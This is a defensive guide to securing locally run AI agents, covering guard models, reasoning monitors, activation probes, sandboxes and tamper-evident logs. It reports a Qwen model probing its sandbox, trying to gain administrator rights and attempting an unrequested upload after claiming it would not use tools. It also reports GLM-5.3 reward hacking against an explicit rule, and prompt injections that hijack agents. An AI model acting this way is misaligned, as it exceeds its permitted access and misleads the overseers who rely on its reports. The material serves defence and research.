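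Guards built for chat also do badly when they can read the whole job. In *AprielGuard*, Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues (2025) at the software company ServiceNow tested a range of guards on 4,326 simulated agent runs of up to 32,000 tokens. They had planted attacks in the prompts, the reasoning, the tool inputs, the agent's memory and messages between agents. Their own 8-billion-parameter guard, also called AprielGuard, gives separate verdicts on whether the content is harmful and whether someone is trying to manipulate the agent.

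| Guard | Harmful content caught | False alarm rate | Attacks caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AprielGuard 8B | 77% | 2% | 91% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 46% | 2% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | 25% | 2% | 13% | 1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 23% | 5% | 18% | 8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 86% | 83% | 82% | 90% |

On ordinary prompts and chats, Llama Guard 3 8B had caught 68% of harmful content with the same false alarm rate. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B seems the most sensitive to harmful content only because it flagged nearly everything. AprielGuard's lead is probably exaggerated, since ServiceNow designed the test and trained the guard on its own synthetic agent runs. But that advantage does not account for the fall in the other guards' scores. Making AprielGuard explain its verdicts did not help. With explanations, it caught 67% of the harmful content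 and 84% of the attacks.

A verdict on a finished run also comes too late to stop a payment made partway through. Guards that judge whole runs well do not always judge the next step well. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that a guard called AgentDoG scored higher on complete runs than the model it was built from, but lower on single actions.

### Writing the rules, or listing the agent's job

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard classifies content using a policy that the owner writes, rather than a fixed list of hazards, and gives reasons for its verdict. The owner can change the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that a policy include instructions for answering, definitions, criteria for what is and is not a violation, and short examples of borderline cases. It suggests keeping the policy to 400 to 600 tokens, avoiding vague words such as "usually",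 and sending unclear cases to a human. A policy for the invoice agent might allow reminders to existing customers, forbid attachments to strangers, and refer any new address to the owner.

A model this flexible is slow and takes up memory. OpenAI runs small classifiers first and sends only the relevant content to the larger model. It also expects a classifier trained on thousands of examples to do better than gpt-oss-safeguard on the task it was trained for. Its smaller version has 20 billion parameters, too many to share a 24 GB card with a 30-billion-parameter agent. The model's poor results in ServiceNow's test may be partly due to the policy, which the ServiceNow team had to write because the model comes without one.

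A guard can use a shorter set of rules by listing the agent's permitted jobs. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber that approves a message only if it matches such a list, which a language model drafts from the agent's code, tools and product requirements. The researchers tested the approach on 2,180 messages to and from four kinds of agent, which handled office work, Slack messages, banking and travel. Some messages were attacks, and others were harmless but meant for a different agent, such as a banking request sent to the travel agent.

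With only a general description of the agent, the guard caught 57% of the out-of-scope messages and wrongly approved 25% of everything it should have blocked. With a list of permitted jobs, revised once after the researchers studied the guard's errors, those figures were 93.5% and 4.7%. It wrongly blocked just under 4% of legitimate messages in both cases. A list of forbidden things did much worse, catching 87% of attacks but only 14.5% of out-of-scope messages. Combining the two lists more than doubled the share of legitimate messages blocked, to 8.2%.

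The comparison is biased towards the list of permitted jobs, because the researchers used that same list to decide which messages were acceptable. A more serious limit for an agent is that the system checks only the user's request and the final reply. If a hidden instruction leads to a payment between the two, the guard never examines the payment. Smaller models also applied the rules too strictly. A 3-billion-parameter model approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests to one of Uber's agents, while the 30-billion-parameter model that Uber chose approved at least 99%. On home hardware, the larger guard would be as big as the agent. The list itself is still easy to write for an agent with a narrow job, but a general assistant's job is too broad to list.

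### Checking each action before it runs

An action-level guard checks the model's tool call before the agent program carries it out. The guard in *AgentDoG2* (2026) receives the user's request, every earlier step, a description of the tools and the proposed action, but not the action's result. It returns a short rationale and a verdict. If the action is unsafe, it also identifies the source of the risk, how the agent went wrong and the harm that would follow.

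How well such guards work depends on where the danger comes from. *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested eleven guards on 1,938 recorded actions from two test sets, AgentDojo and AgentHarm. The attacks in AgentDojo are prompt injections, the careful owner's main worry. StepGuard, which has 4 billion parameters, caught 99% of the unsafe actions there and wrongly flagged 4% of the safe ones. Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen 3.8 27B, used as a guard, caught all the unsafe actions but flagged 35% of the safe ones. In AgentHarm, the user asks for something harmful, as an employee or a child might. StepGuard caught 83% of the unsafe actions in this set and wrongly flagged 32% of the safe ones.

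The researchers then rewrote each action as a shell command, which is how many coding agents act, without changing its effect. On the AgentDojo actions, the false alarm rate of a guard called TS-Guard rose from 8% to 29%. The rates for three other specialised guards rose by 27, 30 and 47 percentage points, while those for StepGuard and the strongest general-purpose models hardly changed. A forty-line program that turned the commands back into the standard form removed the problem, but only because the researchers had written commands that a program could reverse. An agent's own scripts will often be harder to convert. An owner should therefore test a guard on actions from the agent it will protect, written the way that agent writes them.

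### MobileGrail: remembering what the user authorised

The phone guard in *MobileGrail* avoids rereading the whole job by carrying a short record from step to step, which its designers call the task state. The guard rewrites the record at each step and reads it together with the current screen, the proposed action and up to three recent steps. The record has three parts:

- Authorised: what the user has permitted, with any details the agent has looked up for the task and where each one came from.
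- Unauthorised: instructions that arrived through emails, web pages or other screen content, and any action that conflicts with what the user permitted.
- Progress: the operations already completed, so that a second payment does not pass for the first.

In the researchers' example, a user asks the agent to send $30 to Daniel, whose number is in a WhatsApp chat. The agent finds the number at step 2 but selects a recipient with a different number at step 6. By then the chat is no longer among the recent steps, but the number is still in the authorised part of the record, so the guard can detect the conflict. The agent enters the amount at step 7 and taps "Send" at step 8, which only opens a confirmation box. At step 9 it taps "Confirm", which sends the money.

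To train a guard, someone has to decide which steps to label unsafe. Earlier datasets used the same label for a perceived risk, a committed violation and the decision to intervene. If the label goes on the first sign of risk, the guard learns that opening a payment app is itself unsafe, and it interrupts legitimate payments. In one earlier dataset, a storage-cleaning task was labeled "Destructive Actions" at step 7, where the agent only displayed a list of items. The agent did not confirm the removal until step 28. Labeling only the final tap, however, teaches the guard to wait until the last moment.

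MobileGrail distinguishes perceived risk, actions that the user's request cannot explain, and the action that commits the violation. Only the committing action, here step 9, is labelled "unsafe". The label "block" may apply from the first action that the request cannot explain, here step 6, and must apply at step 9. Perceived risk alone, such as suspicious text on the screen, gets neither label. The final stage of training scored the guard's decision to intervene on the same basis. The guard gained two points for blocking the committing action and lost two for allowing it. From step 6 to step 8, it gained and lost nothing. For any other action, it gained one point for allowing it and lost one for blocking it.

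To label actions reliably, the researchers set up 32 Android apps that recorded the effect of every tap, so a violation meant that money had moved or a file had become public, rather than that a model thought the screen looked dangerous. They tested the guard on 210 attacks, each paired with a harmless task that involved the same operations with the user's permission.

| Guard | Violations blocked | Blocked too early | Harmless tasks interrupted |
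|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B before training | 64.5% | 58.6% | 75.7% |
| MobileGrail, built on Qwen3.5-2B | 76.2% | 5.2% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, hosted by Google | 95.5% | 13.4% | 7.6% |

The record accounts for much of the improvement. The researchers tested the guard on 35 pairs of cases in which the agent performed the same action, once with permission and once without. The guard judged both cases correctly in 22 pairs, but in only 7 when the authorised and unauthorised parts of the record were removed. When an ordinary written summary replaced those parts, the guard caught fewer violations and its output was 60% longer, so it helps to list authorised and unauthorised actions separately as well as to keep a record of them.

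MobileGrail also guarded a live agent on 110 tasks containing attacks. Fully successful attacks fell from 13 to 3, and completed tasks rose from 48 to 58, because a blocked agent received an explanation and returned to the user's task. Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18, since an attack stopped halfway counts as partial. These are good results for a guard that never sends a screenshot to anyone. But in the offline test, it allowed a fifth of the violations and interrupted about one in six harmless tasks. Its fastest phone version takes 4.7 seconds per action, or nearly 16 minutes over 200 actions.

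### Reading the agent's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act. This reasoning can reveal the purpose of an action that looks routine. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended monitoring it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warned that the method misses some misbehaviour and could stop working as developers change how they train models. The owner of an open-weight model has the full text of the reasoning because the owner's machine generates it. Writing out the reasoning slows the agent, and an owner who turns it off for speed leaves the guard without reasoning to examine.

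In the ToolRosetta tests, Demirkiran and Ernstberger measured how much an agent's reasoning helps a guard that already reads its actions by deleting only the agent's stated rationale. The share of safe AgentDojo actions that AgentDoG wrongly flagged then rose by 12 percentage points. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, that share fell by 3 points, because the rationale had been repeating the attacker's instruction. Deleting the rationale lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's detection of harmful AgentHarm actions by 4.4 points when the user's request was also withheld, but not when Gemini could read the request. For Gemini, then, the rationale mostly substituted for the request, which a local guard can get directly from the owner.

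UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that visible reasoning is also becoming less reliable to monitor in the newest frontier models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces part of the problem to training. Better base models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on other models' output can give a model more control over what its reasoning shows. Suspicious reasoning is therefore a good reason to stop the agent and investigate, but the guard shouldn't allow a risky action just because the reasoning looks innocent.

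### Reading the model's internal activations

An activation probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the intermediate values computed as the model runs. To build one, a researcher records activations from many examples with known labels, then fits a formula that separates the labels. Anyone running an open-weight model can do this because the activations are computed on their own machine. Customers of closed models usually cannot, because the provider returns only the output.

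Tatsat and Shater (*Beyond the Black Box*, 2026) built two probes at Barclays for agents running on GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. One estimates whether the next step needs a tool. The other rates the next tool call as low risk (mostly looking things up), medium risk (limited changes) or high risk (logging in, sending messages out or running dangerous commands).

Just before each decision, the software averages the activations over the last 32 tokens, at six layers of GPT-OSS or four of Gemma. It passes the averages through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites dense numbers as a long list of features, most of them zero, which people can often label. The first probe then combines the features into a probability:

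p(tool needed) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

Here z is the list of features, w contains the weight learned for each feature in training, and b is a constant. The risk probe uses a three-way version of the same formula.

On examples kept out of training, the tool-need probe was right 75% of the time for GPT-OSS and 71% for Gemma. The risk probe was right 90% of the time for GPT-OSS and 88.5% for Gemma. However, 876 of the 987 GPT-OSS tool calls were low risk, so a probe that always answered "low" would have been right 89% of the time. The risk probe recognised 49 of the 69 high-risk GPT-OSS calls, rated another 17 low, and wrongly rated 20 of the other 918 calls high.

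The tool-need probe can detect when an agent fails to use a tool it needs, which an action-level guard cannot. In a replay of 760 tasks, GPT-OSS failed to use a tool on 34% of the steps that required one, and the probe flagged about three-quarters of those omissions. An invoice agent that guesses a balance instead of looking it up takes no action for a guard to check, but its activations may indicate that it needed the tool.

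The evidence for catching dangerous actions is weaker. The researchers assigned risk levels based on groups of keywords, so the agent program could probably get the same rating by searching the finished tool call for those words. A "high" rating also reflects how serious a call's consequences are, not whether the owner authorised it. The study did not test hijacked agents. Simpler probes that skipped the sparse autoencoder were more accurate on the same data. Tatsat and Shater kept the autoencoder's features so that a reviewer could see the basis for a warning, and several of the strongest features for Gemma concerned passwords and logins.

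A probe adds little delay because the model computes the activations anyway, though the autoencoders need memory. Upkeep is the larger drawback. Without retraining, the tool-need probe still matched the correct answer on a second benchmark 88% of the time for GPT-OSS and 78% for Gemma, but the risk probe transferred less well. A probe trained on one model will not fit another, so an owner who switches models every few months would have to repeat the work. For now, a probe is worth adding for a business that keeps one model in service and has someone to maintain the probe, but it does not replace checking actions.

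### Why most alarms are false

Most of an agent's actions are harmless, so even a guard with good test scores can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A guard that catches 90% of harmful actions finds 9 of them. If its false alarm rate is 2%, it also flags about 200 of the 9,990 harmless actions. The owner gets about 209 alarms, and only about 4% of them are real.

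share of alarms that are real = harmful actions caught ÷ (harmful actions caught + harmless actions flagged)

Catching all 10 harmful actions would raise the share only to 4.8%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.2% would raise it to 31%. Once a guard catches most harmful actions, reducing false alarms helps the owner far more than catching the last few.

The share of a guard's alarms that are correct can be much lower in use than on a benchmark, because harmful runs may be rarer. In ServiceNow's test of AprielGuard, 98% of the guard's alarms about harmful content were correct, and its false alarm rate was 2%. But 59% of the runs were harmful. If the guard had the same detection and false alarm rates where one run in a thousand was harmful, fewer than 4% of its alarms would be correct.

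False alarms also accumulate over a job. If each action has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, a ten-action task has an 18% chance of at least one, and a 200-action job will average about four. MobileGrail's false-alarm rate of one harmless task in six would correspond to a per-action rate just under 2% if the test tasks were as long as its training runs, which averaged about ten steps.

An owner can increase the share of alarms that are real, without a better guard, by using the guard only on actions that are hard to undo. If 500 of the 10,000 actions are hard to undo, including 8 of the 10 harmful ones, the same guard would find about 7 harmful actions and raise about 10 false alarms, so roughly 40% of the alarms would be real. The other two harmful actions would run unchecked, but the owner could reverse them.

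### Blocking, asking or logging

When the guard flags an action, the agent program can block it, ask the owner, or log it and carry on. Stopping the action is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance that the alarm is real, H is the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, and C is the cost of stopping a harmless one. With 9 real alarms for every 200 false ones, H has to be about 22 times C. A mistaken payment of several hundred pounds easily passes that test against a minute's delay. A badly named file does not.

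Answering 209 questions at 30 seconds each takes the owner about an hour and three-quarters, and an owner who sees 22 needless questions for every useful one may start approving actions without reading the questions. Questions are best kept for actions that are hard to undo and that the owner can judge at a glance, for example by checking whether an address belongs to a customer.

Blocking an action disrupts a task less if the agent can try something else. The guard in *OSGuard* (2026) classifies each action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. When it blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent, which then proposes another. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the guard allows a set number of failed attempts, then blocks the call permanently and sends the full history to a person. Without this limit, a hijacked agent could keep rewording a harmful action until the guard allowed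 it.

Logging doesn't stop an action, so it suits actions the owner can reverse. It is also the right way to start with a new guard. Uber first ran its system in "shadow mode", recording verdicts without enforcing them, and used the results to add legitimate requests missing from the list. A private owner can do the same for a week or two, count the false alarms on real work, and only then let the guard interrupt. For the invoice agent, the choices might look like this:

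| Proposed action | Response |
|---|---|
| Search the mailbox or open an invoice | Log |
| Save a draft reminder | Log |
| Send a reminder to a customer's usual address | Log, after a trial period of asking |
| Send a file to an address the owner has not supplied | Ask |
| Pay an account that differs from the one the owner named | Block, and tell the agent why |
| Delete the mailbox or its backups | Block |

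If the agent works overnight, a question blocks the action until someone answers in the morning, so the agent should set that action aside and continue with the rest of the job. When an employer or parent is supervising the user, the question has to go to the supervisor, because the user may have asked for the harmful action.

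## Limiting what the agent can reach

The operating system can enforce fixed limits on what an agent can reach. If the agent's account has no access to the folder that holds the user's tax records, the agent cannot read them, whatever its reason for trying. Such a limit works without predicting whether an action is harmful, a prediction that a guard model will sometimes get wrong. It also uses almost no memory or computing power, because the operating system already checks permissions each time a program opens a file.

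Limits also can't separate acceptable actions from unacceptable ones of the same kind. An agent allowed to email customers can email them anything, and only a guard or a person can judge whether a particular message is acceptable. An owner therefore needs limits to rule out whole classes of action and a guard to judge the actions the limits allow.

### How an offline model reaches the internet

An agent running on a user's own machine can send data out through its tools, though people sometimes assume that a local model cannot. In *Your local model can't reach the internet. Its tools can*, Bartlett (2026) explains that the program that runs the model turns tokens into more tokens without opening a network connection. But the agent program acts on the model's text through a shell, a download tool or a browser, which are ordinary programs with the machine's network access. If the model writes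 a command that uploads a file and the shell runs it, the file leaves the machine. Someone who only chats with the same model, with no tools connected, does not have this problem.

Even an agent with no network access can still get data out by saving a file in a folder that a backup service copies to the cloud. It can also change a script that the owner later runs with their own permissions. Before setting limits, the owner has to work out what every connected tool can reach and which other programs use the agent's files.

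### The upload attempt in Cohere's sandbox

Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published in October 2026, describes an agent that tried to send data out without being asked. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells its own models, was testing Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the files, programs and networks an agent can use. The task, from a Microsoft benchmark of security analysts' work, was to write a rule that detects malicious downloads.

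Constantin (2026) reports in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* that the model was asked to write a rule. Instead, it listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and read the settings for looking up internet addresses. It then tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing, just after writing in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. The upload failed because the sandbox had no route to the internet. Cohere saw such behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the model wrote a correct rule when Cohere ran the same task again.

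Nobody outside Alibaba knows why the model did this, and Alibaba had not commented by the time of the first reports. Cohere said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Many outside researchers favour the second explanation, because a model that practised saving files to Alibaba's servers during training might occasionally do so again. *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang said the company's own models sometimes try creative ways of leaving their sandboxes. No one has produced evidence that Alibaba built the behaviour in.

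Cohere's follow-up tests do not settle the question. The researchers gave the model the opening of its own command and had it complete the line hundreds of times. In 23% to 36% of completions, it wrote the address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. When they added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share with a host on Cohere's watch list rose from 0.5% to 23%.

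*Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026) collects the objections. Cohere's published script only has the model continue text from just before the address and executes nothing, so it cannot measure how often the model would contact such an address unprompted. The 64 addresses the model generated included Amazon and Microsoft hosts and placeholders. Cohere published one record of the original incident, which ends before the result of the upload, and nobody ran other models in the same environment for comparison. Cohere also has a commercial interest, because it sells models to governments and wants them to set rules on where models come from.

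The owner of a local agent can act against such uploads without knowing what causes them. If one call in 100,000 were such an upload, an agent that takes 200 actions a day would have about a 52% chance of making at least one in a year. That rate is an upper estimate from Cohere's test tasks, and the true rate for home use may be far lower. But a network limit stops the upload without having to recognise it, so it avoids the many false alarms that a guard would raise when looking for something so rare.

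### Why the model's own restraint is not a limit

Writing the limits into the agent's instructions saves effort, but the model may not follow them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test by Irregular in which researchers told the model not to output code that it remembered from training. The model repeatedly reproduced such code word for word and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular called this reward hacking, meaning that the model got the result the test rewarded by breaking a rule the test depended on.

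The evidence shows that GLM-5.3 breaks explicit rules, but neither Pogorelec nor AsiaOne reports how often. Pogorelec does report that remembered code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. However, that figure comes from a separate test, in which the model had to find flaws planted in open-source code and no instruction forbade using memory.

A sandbox could not have prevented this violation, because the remembered code was in the model's weights and cutting off the internet does not remove it. But a sandbox can enforce many of the rules that owners care about. For example, an owner can protect the backups by denying the agent's account permission to write to the backup drive, instead of relying on the agent to follow an instruction not to touch them.

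An attacker's hidden instructions may also override the owner's. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives an encouraging result for an earlier model in the same series. The testers ran GLM-5.2 as an office agent with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and hid prompt injection attacks in all three channels to make it carry out one of four malicious tasks. For each model, task and channel, they used one set of cases to find the most effective of 31 publicly available attacks, then measured that attack on a different set. None of the selected attacks hijacked GLM-5.2 on the second set.

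CAISI also used an automated system to search for attacks suited to a particular model, but only on one task and through one channel, with five independent runs. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed models, which had their providers' safeguards switched on. The perfect score therefore applies only to attacks that were already public. An attacker can download the same weights and develop new attacks in private for as long as they like.

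CAISI ran an 8-bit copy of the model on its own cloud servers rather than using Z.ai's service, so the resistance came from the model and not from a provider's filters. That makes the result more relevant to owners who run GLM-5.2 themselves, but a smaller model, or a copy compressed further to fit a laptop, may not resist as well.

### Setting up the limits

The order of setup matters because later limits depend on earlier ones. For example, a firewall rule for the agent's account doesn't restrict the agent if it runs under the owner's account.

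The owner should start by creating a separate user account for the agent, without administrator rights. The operating system then keeps the agent out of the owner's private files by default. This usually fails because the owner starts the agent from their own account to save time, and the files it creates are then listed under the owner's account. It also fails if the owner adds the agent's account to a group with broad permissions or has left private folders open to every user of the machine.

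The agent may also try to gain more rights. In another of Cohere's tests, the Qwen model tried to create a disk in memory, which requires administrator rights. When that failed, it turned to a Linux feature that lets an ordinary account act as administrator inside a private environment. Cornelißen recommends switching this feature off for ordinary accounts. Some sandboxing tools rely on it, so the owner should check afterwards that the sandbox still starts.

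An agent running under a separate account can still read much of the machine, but a sandbox can restrict it to the folders the job needs. Listing what the agent may open is safer than listing what it may not, because anything the owner forgets then stays blocked. A link inside a permitted folder can point to a file outside it, and a badly designed sandbox will let the agent follow the link. A permitted folder may also contain passwords that a programmer saved in a settings file. The owner can test the limit with a dummy file outside the permitted folders. If the agent can open it, the limit has failed.

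Even when a folder limit is correctly enforced, an agent can still cause harm if the owner later runs what it wrote. Version-control software, which keeps the history of a project's files, can run scripts automatically whenever the owner saves a change. These scripts do not appear in the usual list of edits, so the agent should not be able to write to the folder that holds them.

Some jobs require a credential, such as a key that lets a program use an online service. A key that covers only one project and expires after an hour limits what a thief can do with it. This protection is lost if the agent can find the owner's permanent keys, which programs often inherit from the account that starts them, or if it can fetch a new key whenever the old one expires. On a rented cloud server, the address that the Qwen model kept writing in Cohere's follow-up tests may supply such keys, so the owner should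 block it. An expired key that still works is a sign of failure, and so is activity in the service's records from a time when the agent was not running.

The network limit should block every destination the owner has not named. One way is to cut the sandbox off from the internet and send its requests through a proxy, a small program outside the sandbox that passes on only requests to destinations on the owner's list. The list should also leave out other devices on the home or office network. In Irregular's simulated attacks, GLM-5.3 used access to one application to reach internal services and then worked across several machines.

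Network limits can fail without warning. Bartlett applied two such limits as an ordinary user through systemd, the program that starts background services on many Linux computers. Neither stopped his test agent from reaching the internet, and only one left a line in the system log. His first firewall rule did block the agent, but it also refused the last packets of every other user's connections. The rule passed all his tests and stayed in place for about six hours until he noticed the errors in the kernel log.

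Even with a working list of permitted sites, an agent that may contact a code-hosting site can upload the owner's files to a stranger's account there. Looking up a web address also sends a little text to an outside server, and that text can carry data even if the connection that follows fails. The owner can look for unusually large uploads to permitted sites and should also keep a record of blocked calls. According to Cornelißen, Cohere noticed the attempted upload only because it could see the calls its sandbox had blocked.

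The last limit is human confirmation for irreversible actions, such as sending a payment or publishing code. The agent program must show the actual command or recipient, not the model's description of it, and each approval should cover one action. The agent must be unable to approve its own requests or edit the file that lists which actions need approval. Confirmation fails most often because the owner stops reading the requests. A series of approvals, each given within a second or two, is a warning sign, but the owner may not notice a mistaken approval until the money is gone. Keeping backups where the agent cannot write to them makes fewer actions irreversible, so the owner has fewer requests to review.

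### Setting limits for a coding agent on a laptop

Suppose a programmer wants an agent running Qwen 3.8 27B to fix bugs in one project on a laptop. The programmer could use nono, a tool that uses the sandboxing built into macOS to confine the agent program to one working folder and a connection to the local model server. A virtual machine would isolate the agent more strongly, but it would take memory that the model needs, which is why Winkler chose nono in *The Sandboxed Local Agent*. Winkler found that every tool considered had some current security or design problem, so the programmer should not rely on a tool's description of what it blocks.

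The programmer's limits might look like this:

| | Allowed | Not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Read | A copy of the project, the installed programming tools and saved documentation | The owner's home folder, browser data, keys and other projects |
| Write | The project copy and one temporary folder | The project's version-control folder, the agent program's settings and everything else |
| Contact | The model server on the same laptop, and one source of software packages through the proxy | All other internet addresses, the home router and other local devices |
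| Credentials | A key that works only with the model server | The owner's email, cloud and code-hosting accounts |
| After confirmation | Installing a new package | Publishing code, which the owner does from their own account after reading the changes |

The project copy should not be in a folder that a cloud service backs up automatically. Installing a package runs code written by strangers, so it happens inside the sandbox even after the owner approves it.

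The programmer then tests every limit before giving the agent real work, using dummy files and ordinary web pages so that nothing is lost if a limit fails. The test commands must run through the agent program's own tools, since a separate terminal window may have different permissions.

| Limit | Harmless check | Result if the limit works |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Ask which account is running, then try to list a folder that only administrators can open | The agent's account name, then a refusal |
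| Reading | Open a dummy text file in the owner's documents folder | Refusal |
| Links | Open the same file through a link placed in the project | Refusal |
| Writing | Create an empty file in a shared folder outside the project | Refusal, and no new file |
| Credentials | List the names of the keys available to the agent | Only the key for the model server |
| Internet | Load an ordinary web page that is not on the list | No connection, and an entry in the record of blocked calls |
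| Address lookup | Look up the address of that page | No answer |
| Local network | Load the home router's login page | No connection |
| Package source | Load the package source's index | The page loads |
| Confirmation | Ask for a small, well-known package, then decline | The package is not installed |

The programmer should also load the blocked web page from their own account. If it fails there too, the laptop may be offline, and the agent's failure to load the page doesn't show that the block works. The check on the package source guards against the opposite mistake, a rule so strict that the agent can't work and the owner soon turns the rule off. Bartlett's experience with the firewall is a reason to also read the system log for errors that affect other users.

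Passing these checks rules out the most likely mistakes but not a determined attempt to escape. Winkler's longer list of tests also covers the clipboard, the screen, other running programs and attempts to gain extra rights. The programmer should repeat the checks after updating the operating system, the sandbox or the agent program, because any of these updates can change how the limits work.

With such a short list, the agent will sometimes fail at legitimate work, such as looking up an error message online. The programmer can check the record of blocked calls to see what the agent was missing, then save the documentation locally or add one destination to the list. Each new destination needs its own check, because it may give the agent a way to send files out as well as bring information in.

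### When the owner lifts the limits

Anyone with the administrator password can undo this configuration in minutes. Even a careful owner may do so by accident or out of impatience, for example by restarting a stalled job from their own account. An employer or parent who keeps the password can prevent this, but only on the machine they control. An owner who wants the agent to cause harm has no reason to set the limits.

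## Keeping records and proving to others what ran

After an agent runs, its owner may need to find out why a payment went to the wrong account, or to show a customer that the agent never sent their file to anyone else. A hosting company's log would help with both, but on a private machine the owner can edit the log, so others have little reason to believe it.

### What to record

A log is most useful when each entry follows one action from proposal to result. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose a format with eight fields. For the agent that chases unpaid invoices, an entry might look like this:

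| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Email a reminder for invoice 118 to a new address |
| Guard verdict | Ask the owner, under version 3 of the rules |
| Human approval | Owner approved at 10:02, with the exact question the owner saw |
| What ran | The recipient, message and attachment that the mail program received |
| Result | The mail server accepted the message |
| Sources | Hashes of the invoice and of the email that supplied the address |
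| Software | Versions of the agent program, its tools and its add-ons |
| Delegation | None, since no other agent requested the action |

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file or a piece of text. Changing a single character produces a different hash, so the log can identify a long document by its hash without containing the document.

The owner of an open-weight model should also record the hash of the model file, its quantisation, the guard's version and threshold, and the sandbox settings. The model's name alone is not enough, because quantised copies of the same model can behave quite differently, as Bartlett's test of a heavily compressed Qwen model showed.

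Approvals need the same precision. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) points out that a logged click on "confirm" shows only that the interface registered a click under somebody's account. In the paper's example of a sound rule, the approval specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a server separate from the agent records it before the email goes out, though this record still cannot show what the person understood.

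Separate fields also make the log easier to search. In a simulated prompt injection, Bindschaedler's team looked for the guard's decision on a destructive command. A keyword search of an ordinary log returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned just that one.

Storage is cheap. If the agent takes 2,000 actions a day and each entry takes 4 KB, the log grows as follows:

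2,000 × 4 KB = 8 MB a day

8 MB × 183 days ≈ 1.5 GB in six months

That is about a tenth the size of Willison's copy of Qwen 3.8 27B. But 4 KB holds only about 650 words. Saving every web page and email the agent reads, at perhaps 40 KB each, would bring the total to about 15 GB and fill the log with other people's correspondence. The owner can store hashes of most sources and keep full copies only of those that led to hard-to-undo actions.

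Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's written reasoning out of the log because it raises privacy concerns and providers' contracts may forbid logging it. Someone running a downloaded model has no such contract. Since the reasoning can help explain a failure, an owner might keep it for a few days and then delete it.

### What the record exposes about people

A complete log of an agent's work also records information about the people involved. The invoice agent's log shows which customers are behind on their bills, though none of them agreed to this. A personal assistant's log may cover its owner's health, finances and arguments. A workplace agent's log shows an employer when each employee started work, what they asked for help with and how often they changed their mind.

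Attackers can also target the log. If an agent can read its own log, a single prompt injection could make it leak the entire contents. The program that writes the log should therefore run under a different account from the agent, and the agent should have no permission to read or change the file.

Encryption can limit what an investigator sees. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the content of each log entry with its own key, so an owner can reveal three entries out of a thousand and keep the rest private. The other entries stay private only if the investigator accepts just those three keys. The software derives each batch of entry keys from a single key, and a court that obtains that key can read everything in the batch.

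The owner can delete personal details without invalidating the log. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorisation system for agents in which the log's integrity check covers a hash of each entry's content instead of the content itself, so the remaining log still passes after the owner erases the content at the end of a set period. A short item such as a phone number needs more care, because anyone can recover it from a plain hash by trying every possible number. Bindschaedler and colleagues also caution that whether such erasure satisfies European privacy law depends on the details that remain.

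### A log that reveals later edits

A tamper-evident log links its entries so that changing one of them disturbs the rest. The simplest design is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small working version, which starts from a fixed word, "GENESIS", and computes every hash in the same way:

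entry's hash = SHA-256 (event + previous entry's hash)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function whose output runs to 64 characters. The hashes below are short, invented stand-ins.

| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Entry's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened invoice 118 | GENESIS | 7c1 |
| 2 | Emailed the customer list to an unknown address | 7c1 | b42 |
| 3 | Saved a draft reminder | b42 | 5fd |

Suppose someone later changes entry 2 to "Emailed a reminder to the customer". Its hash becomes, say, 9e0. Entry 3 still contains b42, so a program that recalculates the chain finds a mismatch at entry 3. Deleting entry 2 would also cause a mismatch there.

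Whoever controls the machine can make the false log consistent by putting 9e0 into entry 3 and recalculating that entry's hash, which becomes 1a7. A computer can do the same for a log of 2,000 entries in a moment.

An outside copy of the latest hash prevents this. If the owner emailed 5fd to an accountant on Monday evening, the forged chain ending in 1a7 will not match. The accountant learns nothing about the agent's work from the hash but can later confirm that the log up to Monday evening has not changed. Later entries can still be rewritten, so sending a hash every hour protects the log better than sending one every day. The owner must also keep the log itself, because nobody can reconstruct the events from the hash.

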